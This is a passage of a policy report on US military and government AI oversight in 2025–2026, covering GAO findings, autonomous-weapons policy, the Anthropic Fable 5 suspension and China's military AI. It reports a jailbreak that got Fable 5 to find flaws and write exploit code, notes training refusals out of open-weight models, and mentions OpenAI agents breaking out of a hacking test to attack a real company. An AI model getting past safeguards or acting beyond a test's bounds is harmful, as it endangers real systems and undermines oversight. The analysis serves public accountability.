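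Most teams had taken at least initial steps, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report republished by the public radio station KJZZ. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. Four said the project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

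The six teams that identified risks are the least worrying, because they must have looked for them. The other four may have looked and found none, or may not have looked yet.

The answer about requirements is more serious. A requirement is something a system must do before the military accepts it, such as recognising a tank at a given distance, so a contractor has little reason to build in a safeguard that isn't required. NPR's wording could mean that the requirements conflicted with the tenets, but EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that "no requirements" matched them, which suggests that the teams had left the tenets out.

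Monitoring matters because a system that passed its tests can get worse in use. If an enemy changes its camouflage, target recognition software may start to miss vehicles, and its operators may not notice unless somebody compares its output with what was there. An official may not know whether a system will be monitored because the project is far from deployment or because another office is responsible. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage.

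Ten projects are a small part of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026. Even if the GAO had drawn the ten at random, the answers would fit a wide range of possibilities:

| Answer | Officials | Share of all projects consistent with this (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Team identified operational risks | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Requirements not aligned with the tenets | 4 of 10 | 12–74% |
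| Didn't know about continuous monitoring | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The GAO selected the projects and relied on what officials said about their own work, so even these ranges may be wrong. The survey can't show how common the gaps are, but a few exceptions are enough to show that the Pentagon does not apply its tenets consistently.

The Responsible AI Division, which helps the rest of the Pentagon apply the tenets, had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. Officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while their office was being restructured. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were unfinished in April. The council where different parts of the Pentagon discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.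 Officials from four of those parts said that closer cooperation could have eased difficulties they had during that time.

The Pentagon agreed with both of the GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication. However, the GAO also still lists as open a 2023 recommendation that the Pentagon make someone responsible for working out who belongs to its AI workforce. The GAO has now asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act.

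Hegseth's deadlines did not cause all of this. In November 2024, before he took office, the Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (DoD OIG, 2024) found that the Pentagon's AI office was overdue on some of its work. The council also stopped meeting under Biden and resumed under Trump.

But the Trump administration did change whom the AI office answers to. The office used to report directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the deputy secretary made it report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead, to speed up the adoption of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The under secretary is Emil Michael, who later negotiated with Anthropic. The few people who promote responsible AI now work for an official whose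 main task is to get AI into service quickly. He might use his authority to have their advice followed, but their office no longer reports directly to the deputy secretary, who could overrule him.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires their designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

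The Pentagon has deliberately left the word "appropriate" flexible. American diplomats told a UN meeting in 2018 that the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that it does not require manual control. A commander might, for example, send a drone to destroy air defence radars in a set area over the next 30 minutes. The drone finds a radar and attacks it without anyone approving that particular strike. The commander can still have exercised appropriate judgment by choosing the area, the time limit and the type of target, provided the commander knew how the drone behaves. Under the directive, the drone must also stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish within those limits.

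The commander therefore cannot judge the risk of sending the drone if nobody has tested, for example, whether it mistakes a weather radar for a military one. Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Military Times that human judgment over a weapon requires rigorous testing and training so that its users understand its limits.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They consider whether the design allows for human judgment, whether tests were realistic and whether lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Some weapons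 are exempt, such as supervised guns that defend a crewed ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review, but not the legal check, when the military need is urgent.

In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update this policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. The deadline was 3 September, counting from the signing of NSPM-11. There is no public sign of a new version, so it is unclear whether the policy has changed.

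The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update without publishing it. In April, it revised its targeting doctrine, the official guide to how the armed forces decide what to attack, without announcing the change. The new edition describes current practice as one in which a human initiates actions and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the Bloomberg report in English. It says that the speed of future wars and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not include any.

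A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. But someone has to write the missing guidelines before then, and the directive would be the natural place for them. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points to a more basic gap, the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

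A law passed in December 2023 requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of modifying the directive. A change could also affect OpenAI, whose contractual limit on autonomous weapons may depend on what the directive requires.

Trump has ordered his own agencies to make their AI reliable, but his administration has resisted commitments of this kind abroad. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva in early September, three months after that order. During the talks, the United States and Russia pressed for changes to safeguards that many other countries supported, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*. The campaign group Human Rights Watch, which followed the talks, said the final text no longer referred to the reliability and predictability of such weapons.

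It isn't clear which country asked for those deletions. A government can also want reliable weapons but refuse to let other states judge whether it has them. The final text still recognises that human judgment and control are necessary to comply with the laws of war. But the American position suggests that the administration wants to set the standard itself and remain free to change it.

### Stricter rules for code and data

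Some procedures have become more demanding. On 31 August 2026, after months of security testing, the Pentagon added ChatGPT to the AI tools its staff may use for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The testers evidently did not cut their work short to meet Hegseth's 30-day target. Slow procedures may explain the delay as much as caution does. Security testing also usually checks whether outsiders can break in or data can leak out, so a chatbot can pass and still give a supply officer wrong figures.

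On the same day, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed an instruction on software that took effect on 8 September. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the instruction encourages developers to use AI but treats any code that AI writes as "unverified input". Reviewers must check the code for security flaws, safety problems and subtle bugs before developers add it to a program, and the developers remain fully accountable for it.

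Suppose a programmer asks a model to rewrite the part of a missile launcher's software that prevents accidental firing. The new code goes through the same security tests as code written by hand. Because it affects safety, a person must also review and approve it. The team records which model and version it used, so if that version turns out to make a particular mistake, the Pentagon can look for the same mistake elsewhere.

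According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Davies also requires the tools' suppliers to guarantee by contract that they won't use government data or prompts to train models for anyone else, and to let designated officials audit and monitor the use of their services. In this setting, the Pentagon evidently accepts that somebody should monitor what its staff do with AI, as long as the government chooses who.

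The instruction also fills part of a gap the GAO found by requiring the people in charge of an AI system to check its performance before deployment and throughout operation. Czyz told NPR that the 2021 tenets were only a memo, without the force of a department instruction. Davies's rules do have that force, so an official who now says "I don't know" about monitoring may be admitting to breaking a rule rather than neglecting a guideline. However, it is too early to tell how well the rules are enforced.

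### Fewer testers and more waivers

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The services run most of the tests, but the office approves the plans for major programmes, checks the results and reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. A major weapon cannot normally go into full production until the office has reported.

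In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to about 45. He argued that much of its work was redundant and not required by law, and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. For the following year, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, more than forty times the expected savings.

AI increases the need for independent testers. A new missile behaves much the same from one year to the next, but a new AI model can behave quite differently from the one it replaces, so under Hegseth's 30-day target testers would have to repeat their work several times a year. In April 2026 the GAO found that agencies had struggled to test AI early and evaluate it continuously because the systems vary so much, according to Biometric Update, a trade news site. Halving the office will not make this easier, though a smaller office may still carry out its legal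 duties, and some of its work may well have duplicated the services' own.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs border control and immigration enforcement, revised its AI policy to let its chief AI officer waive any requirement, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS", according to MeriTalk. The officer must consult relevant officials and record the reasons, and cannot waive a law, a regulation or government-wide policy.

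The department still prohibits staff from relying on AI alone to arrest or search someone or to deny a person benefits. However, a single official can now waive a prohibition that rests only on the department's own policy. The official could use this power sensibly, for instance to permit a harmless test that a ban happens to cover. But the people affected may never hear of a waiver, and the same official is also responsible for promoting the use of AI.

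DHS also narrowed its rule on human oversight. The previous version covered AI that affects safety or rights and any AI the agency used for significant or final decisions. The new one covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects. The Biden administration's government-wide definition of AI that affects rights also referred to a "principal basis", so the change is smaller than it looks. DHS dropped the separate protection for significant decisions in which AI plays a lesser part, such as an officer's decision to detain a traveller for several reasons, one of them a software alert.

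The Pentagon has also made delay harder to justify, for example in approving weapons that bring down drones. According to a press release that The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat a late approval as an operational risk and explain any refusal in writing to the task force responsible for these weapons. The release mentions no such requirement for approvals, which gives busy reviewers a reason to approve requests.

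Other parts of this policy seem sensible. The services no longer repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless something important has changed, which is close to what Courtney proposed for AI. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Ten days may be enough to review a net that catches drones, but a weapon that chooses its own targets would raise harder questions.

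### The autonomous warfare command

A new headquarters for drones and robots will probably be the largest test of the Pentagon's caution. On 30 September, Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Each service will have its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth had already created a post for a manager of unmanned systems who reports directly to senior leaders (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

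The project's leaders set a tight timetable in a memo of 30 November, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). They plan to discuss the necessary powers with Congress by the end of December, send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January, and have the command begin operating on 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation, they wrote, the Secretary can "delegate available authorities as necessary".

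This plan may be lawful. National Law Review explains that the president can create a command himself if he notifies Congress within 60 days, although the Senate must confirm its commander and the planned budget and purchasing powers may require a statute. But the memo treats Congress as helpful but not essential.

Creating the command does not by itself loosen any rule. Many of its drones will have human pilots, and one headquarters could test them more consistently than several separate offices. The effect depends largely on who does the testing. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would create a similar command with its own operational test authority. The people who understand drones best would evaluate them without waiting for an overworked central office. But the same commander would also be responsible for getting the drones into service, and Congress created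 the independent test office to keep those two jobs separate.

### Whether caution has given way or moved

The simplest reading of this record is that officials set caution aside when they face deadlines. They were slow to fill posts and finish plans even before 2025, and Hegseth then increased the pressure to move quickly. In September three Democratic senators complained in a letter that the agencies had put rapid adoption ahead of "effective governance". By June, Michael was also recommending AI for the reports that Congress requires from him. According to Fortune (2026), he told an audience that a model could draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. This could free experts for better work, but it could also mean that fewer of them think through the questions Congress asked. Davies's instruction on unverified output covers code, not reports.

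A more favourable reading is that caution has moved from ethics offices to engineering and security staff. An engineer who can reject unsafe code may prevent more accidents than an adviser who circulates principles, and the people who built the target recognition software know its faults better than a three-person division does. Davies's instruction supports this reading well, because it turned vague advice into specific duties and said who has to carry them out. The Pentagon also had practical reasons to do this, since leaked data or faulty code would quickly cause trouble for Davies's own office.

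The cuts to the test office are hard to reconcile with the favourable reading. Its engineers and analysts test whether weapons work, so a department that was moving its caution to technical experts would have had reason to expand the office. The services' own testers may have taken over some of the work, but they belong to the organisations that want the weapons. Caution seems to have moved to technical experts for software and data security, but weakened in the independent testing of weapons.

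The favourable reading also covers only part of what the ethics offices were supposed to do. A code reviewer can confirm that a surveillance program works and that outsiders cannot steal the results, but someone else has to decide whether the agency should have the program. At DHS, that could be an official with the new power to waive prohibitions.

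## Governments that restrict AI for everyone else

In early 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for keeping two limits on the model it supplied to the Pentagon, but in June the government pressed the company into tightening the limits on a model it sold to everyone else.

A state can want unrestricted AI for itself and restrictions for everyone else without contradicting itself. Since 1986, American law has barred civilians from buying newly made machine guns, while soldiers and police can still have them. AI complicates this arrangement because the state and the public often use the same underlying model, and only the developer's safeguards make one version safer to sell than another. A government that wants this arrangement therefore needs developers to build effective safeguards for the public version, even though it wants them removed from its own.

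### Who gets which version

Developers now sell their most dangerous models with different safeguards for different customers. Anthropic began in April by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. About 50 organisations, including the NSA, had it by the end of that month, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

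On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of a successor, described in its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Both use the same underlying model. In Fable 5, the public version, classifiers flag requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to collect the model's answers to train a rival. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing members get Mythos 5, which doesn't have the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones.

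Even the trusted customers accept some monitoring. Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days so that it can spot attacks spread over many requests, but it can't monitor Claude Gov this way. When a bank uses Mythos 5 to find flaws in its own software, the model refuses less, but Anthropic can see more of the bank's work than of the Pentagon's.

AI companies still tier access to their models. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Similarly, OpenAI does not sell ordinary customers the GPT-6 Astra cyber capabilities that Britain's AISI measured.

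At first Anthropic chose its own partners. In late April it wanted to add about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120, and the White House objected, partly over security, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Edge Singapore relates another reason, which the Wall Street Journal attributed to unnamed sources, that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more users without affecting the government's own use. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

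An official who fears attacks wants few people to have the model, whoever they are, while one who fears a shortage wants to save it for the government, leaving less for companies that need it to repair their own systems. If the Journal's sources were right, the fear of a shortage is the most direct evidence that the government wanted a strong model for itself and less access for others.

The US government then gained more say over who got access. In an executive order on 2 June, the White House invited developers to choose "trusted partners" together with the government. A week later, Anthropic promised to expand access to Mythos 5 "in consultation with the US government". By the end of June, the Commerce Department was approving the recipients.

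### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), he required the company to get a licence before providing the Mythos or Fable models to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export.

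The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The primary documents give two reasons for the order. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards.

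These reasons are related, since a jailbreak matters more if a foreign spy agency can use it. But the jailbreak explains only the order against Fable 5. Partners with Mythos 5 already had the cyber safeguards turned off, so the worry about that model must have been who might get access.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the jailbreak more fully. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same work, many less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried on the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

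If Anthropic is right, foreign spies could get elsewhere anything the order kept from them. The company was judging its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. In the government's defence, one narrow jailbreak may be a sign of worse ones. In a brief period of testing before the launch, AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would remove a whole class of protections at once. An official who knew that might reasonably have taken the Amazon report more seriously than its contents warranted.

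The administration also blamed Anthropic, saying the company had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave Congress a more technical explanation in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He added that such evaluations were the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre.

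This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Both claims come from Anthropic's side, and without CAISI's own assessment, we can't tell whether its findings supported the order or whether officials acted first and asked the testers afterwards.

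There is no direct evidence that this was another punishment, though the earlier feud with the Pentagon gives reason to suspect it. The concern extended beyond one company, since an OpenAI model also went through government reviews, which OpenAI called unsustainable.

Unexpectedly, the version with fewer safeguards returned first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to organisations named in an annex to his letter, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the restricted version, stayed offline. This order makes sense if the danger lies in unknown users, because Lutnick knew who was on the list. It also meant that for a few days government-approved users had access to a powerful hacking model while the public could not use even the restricted version.

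Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, and to help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company also announced that it would give officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, along with "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the department can reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

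Anthropic also trained a new classifier. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. In this case, government pressure left the public with a more restricted model, which counts against the simplest form of the state demand argument's fifth premise, that what governments want from developers makes public models less safe. How much safer the model is depends on whether the blocked behaviour was ever dangerous, which Anthropic denies.

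### What Washington asks of public models

Klare writes that Donald Trump began his second term by ordering officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced AI. Trump was reluctant to sign the June executive order. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House had a nearly identical draft ready in late May and had invited AI executives to the signing before abruptly postponing it. On 21 May Trump explained that he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", apparently America's lead in AI, as quoted by the newsletter binarybreakaway (2026) in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*.

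The main change before he signed the order was to how long the government may have a model before the developer's other trusted partners get it. The draft allowed up to 90 days, the final order allows 30, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under the order, a developer can ask during development whether its model will count as a "covered frontier model". That depends only on the model's cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

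The order kept all this voluntary and authorised no compulsory licence. Ten days later, Lutnick demanded a licence under a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so he did not breach the order. But Kessler told Congress that any company thinking of skipping the order's procedure now knows that his bureau can restrict who gets the company's models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, had already noted that the order was voluntary in form but set up a substantial system for review.

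The legal basis for the threat is uncertain. Export control specialists told Reuters that customers use these models by remote access, which the export rules do not control. Anthropic obeyed, so no court has ruled on the point. The company says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, similarly complained that officials were making major policy in private letters to individual companies.

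Later measures have required less. The White House Accord of 29 September is a voluntary pledge, and in October Trump asked the Super Intelligence Force for a report on AI risks.

Trump's dislike of regulation and Lutnick's order both leave officials unrestrained by a published rule. In the executive order, Trump wrote that his administration refuses "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Yet a published rule would also have restrained the government. Anthropic would have known in advance what sort of jailbreak justifies taking a model offline, and would have had grounds to object. Without such a rule, officials can leave developers alone for months and then stop one of them in an afternoon.

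Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wants AI companies to restrict their own models. On 4 June he said he was worried about the "cyber weapons" they were releasing, such as Mythos, and that they had a responsibility "to be careful and thoughtful" (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). Three months earlier he had signed the memorandum labelling Anthropic a risk, partly because the company wanted to keep limits on the Pentagon's use of its models. His two positions are compatible if developers are responsible for preventing outsiders from misusing their models and the government is responsible for its own use.

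Restricting public models while keeping the government's own unrestricted is harder in practice. The methods Anthropic researchers use to train a model to refuse a criminal's request for help with a break-in could also make it refuse an intelligence officer's. Since the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, a developer has to assume that the Pentagon may treat such training as careful work in the public model but as "manipulation" in the one it buys. A company can solve this problem by building separate versions, if it can afford to.

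### Tests with the safeguards off

Intelligence officers ask for models with the safeguards off, and so do government testers, who use them to find out how dangerous a model is.

Fable 5 shows why governments need to test models without their safeguards. Anthropic reports that its classifiers keep the model from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, so a tester with only the public version would score it zero and might call it harmless. Without those classifiers, the same model is Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the strongest in the world at cyber work. A test of the public version measures the safeguards and gives little evidence of what a thief could do with the model after removing them.

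AISI's 2026 results depended on this access. The two Astra models had their cyber safeguards off when they attacked its simulated hardened network, and they succeeded in every run they completed. British officials who advise companies on security could then warn them what to prepare for. If AISI had insisted on safe versions, the officials would have learned about these capabilities much later, possibly from an attacker.

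Testers also need the public version with its safeguards on, because the risk depends on how easily someone can get past them. Outside researchers whom Anthropic rewarded for finding weaknesses spent more than 1,000 hours testing Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, but AISI made progress towards one in its short trial.

A tester's request for an unrestricted model can look the same as an intelligence agency's, but the two use the model differently. AISI needs it for a limited time, runs it on simulated networks and publishes at least some of its findings. An intelligence agency wants to use it on real networks for as long as it stays useful, and keeps the results secret.

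The US executive order makes the two harder to tell apart, because it has the director of the NSA, a spy agency, judge the models. The agencies share the results with developers "as appropriate". The order requires conditions on how the government uses a model during its 30 days, but leaves officials and developers to work them out. If those conditions did not rule out real operations, the NSA could hack with a new model for a month before the hospitals and banks at risk from it could use it to check their own systems. There is no public evidence that the agency has done this. A simple safeguard would be to limit testers to simulated networks and have someone outside the NSA check the logs.

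Testing is itself risky. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test and attacked a real company. An unrestricted copy can also leak. These risks are reasons to keep the number of testers small and their computers well isolated. They don't justify testing only the safe versions, because a criminal who steals a model will remove its safeguards.

### One government, several jobs

In spring 2026, some parts of the US government were excluding Anthropic while others were courting it. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in March and was defending that decision in court. In mid-April, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told cabinet departments that his office was setting up protections so they could begin using Anthropic's Mythos, according to Analytics Insight's *White House to Provide Anthropic Mythos Access to US Agencies* (2026).

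On 17 April the White House held what it called a "productive and constructive" meeting with the company. When reporters asked Trump about it, he answered "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by the end of the month his staff were drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation. The Pentagon continued its move to other suppliers anyway, and in June Michael said the move was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk.

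Judge Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, treated the talks about Mythos as evidence against the government. Officials who truly believed that Anthropic might poison its software, she reasoned, would not discuss using its newest model in sensitive work. That is a fair inference about a single person. A government has many officials, and they answer for different failures:

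| Body | What it would be blamed for | What it sought in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's leadership | A model that refuses or fails during an operation | Use of models for anything lawful |
| NSA | Missed intelligence, or a break-in to government networks | Mythos for its own work |
| Federal chief information officer | A break-in at a civilian agency | Mythos for civilian agencies |
| Commerce's export control bureau | An American model in the hands of Chinese or Russian intelligence | A licence for every foreign user |
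| CAISI | A danger that it missed before release | Early access to models and their safeguards |
| The President | Losing the lead in AI to another country | No rules that slow developers |

Each position is reasonable given the job. Barbaccia would have had to explain a break-in that Mythos could have prevented, and Hegseth would have had to explain a model that failed soldiers. Neither had much reason to consider the other's problem, so the White House's interest in Mythos does not prove that Hegseth's fear was unfounded.

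Differences between agencies cannot explain everything, though. The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, so the same department was excluding Anthropic while using its strongest model. A day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael himself wrote to Amodei that a deal was "very close". On this evidence, Judge Lin's inference is much stronger. All these officials also work for the President, who could have settled the matter and apparently left it to them.

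The June suspension looks more like one office acting on the danger it was responsible for than a government plan to keep the best models for itself and its friends. Trump's executive order had told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Ten days later, Lutnick's letter led Anthropic to cut off everyone, including allies and companies that were using Mythos 5 to protect critical infrastructure. A government trying to reserve the best models for itself and its friends would be unlikely to cut off its own partners. Kessler confirmed that no other departments had reviewed the letter, and said that this kind of letter did not require it, so it seems nobody represented the hospitals' interests in the decision.

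Officials therefore pushed developers for stronger limits where the officials themselves would have to explain a failure, and for weaker ones where the limits got in the way of their own work. None of the bodies in the table would normally be blamed if an intelligence agency lawfully used a model to profile a city's residents, and none of them asked a developer to keep a limit that would prevent it.

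## China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

The US government restricts AI for the public while resisting limits on its own use. This may be peculiar to the United States, or governments may generally do this once AI becomes useful to their armed forces. China, the European Union and the United Kingdom are a good test because they treat AI for the public very differently. This section compares what each requires of models for the public, what it seeks for its own forces, and which law covers those forces.

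### China's rules for public models

China restricts what public chatbots may generate. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and bar them from producing content that incites people to subvert state power. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

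Under a Chinese technical standard of February 2024, developers keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample. They keep another bank of at least 500 questions that it should answer, many of them about Chinese politics, history and culture, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. The limit on refusals resembles the Pentagon's wish for "minimal refusal rates", but it applies to chatbots for the public.

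Many of these rules protect the Communist Party, though the standard also covers discrimination and privacy. Chinese officials also worry about the technology itself. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 lists loss of human control among the risks of AI.

The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and leave out organisations that use generative AI only internally. They don't mention the People's Liberation Army (PLA), but they presumably don't apply to its internal systems, which are not public services. Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA and makes its own regulations. The Data Security Law of 2021, for example, leaves the protection of military data to the commission. Outsiders know little about any rules it has made for language models.

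### What the PLA tries to buy

The best evidence of what the PLA wants comes from its requests for proposals. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests published in 2023 and 2024. Units asked for software to predict social unrest abroad and at home, to match intelligence from several sources to a target's location, and to control more than 80 aircraft at once. They also asked for tools to make deepfakes and to scan people's posts on Chinese social media. It is often unclear whether the surveillance tools were meant to monitor soldiers, other Chinese citizens or foreigners.

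Some requests specified how accurate the product had to be. One called for cameras with an error rate below one in 10 million, and another for software that could recognise a face from the side with up to 97% accuracy. Chinese buyers, like American ones, evidently care whether AI works. However, the advertisements don't show whether anyone tested the products against these figures.

Many of the contracts were small and had to be finished within three to six months. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA was experimenting and looking for suppliers outside the traditional defence industry. They found no requests for major weapons, and they could not tell which proposals led to working systems.

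Since 2025, Chinese military buyers have often asked for DeepSeek, a Chinese company's family of open-weight models that anyone can download. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, the People's Liberation Army called for tools based on these models in dozens of procurement documents within six months, and defence companies won contracts to build AI tools for the armed forces. In a report carried by BusinessWorld, Reuters said it had seen a dozen tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek but could not verify all of those Jamestown had seen. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 notice from a military unit in Anhui province seeking a simulated network for cyber training. The network had to work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent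 attack" and "intelligent penetration".

These sources differ in how much they prove:

| Source | What it is evidence of | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| PLA requests and tenders | What units wanted, and sometimes which model | Whether anyone delivered it and whether it works |
| Contract awards | The PLA chose companies to build AI tools | How many soldiers use the tools, and for what |
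| Patents and research papers | Researchers designed such systems | Whether the systems are in service |
| Press reports of use | Some non-combat work, for example in a military hospital | Use in combat |

The last row rests on a South China Morning Post report from March 2025, relayed in *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) by FDD, an American think tank that favours a hard line on China. In the version carried by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters cautioned that patents do not necessarily indicate working technology and that it could not establish whether all the products had been built. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, lists foreign and Chinese models that the PLA "very likely" uses for intelligence work, which is an analyst's judgement rather than an observation.

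### Open weights as a way round a supplier's terms

An open-weight model gives an army, without negotiation, much of what the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes the weights of such models as "free to download, use, and modify". An army can train away the model's refusals, as the Pentagon can with Nvidia's open models, run it without the classifiers, and keep its use hidden from the developer. Only the licence still restricts the army, and the developer cannot enforce it against a user it doesn't know about.

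PLA researchers had used an American model this way before DeepSeek became famous. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT from Meta's Llama. Meta's licence banned military use at the time, and the company called this unauthorised, but it could not switch the copy off.

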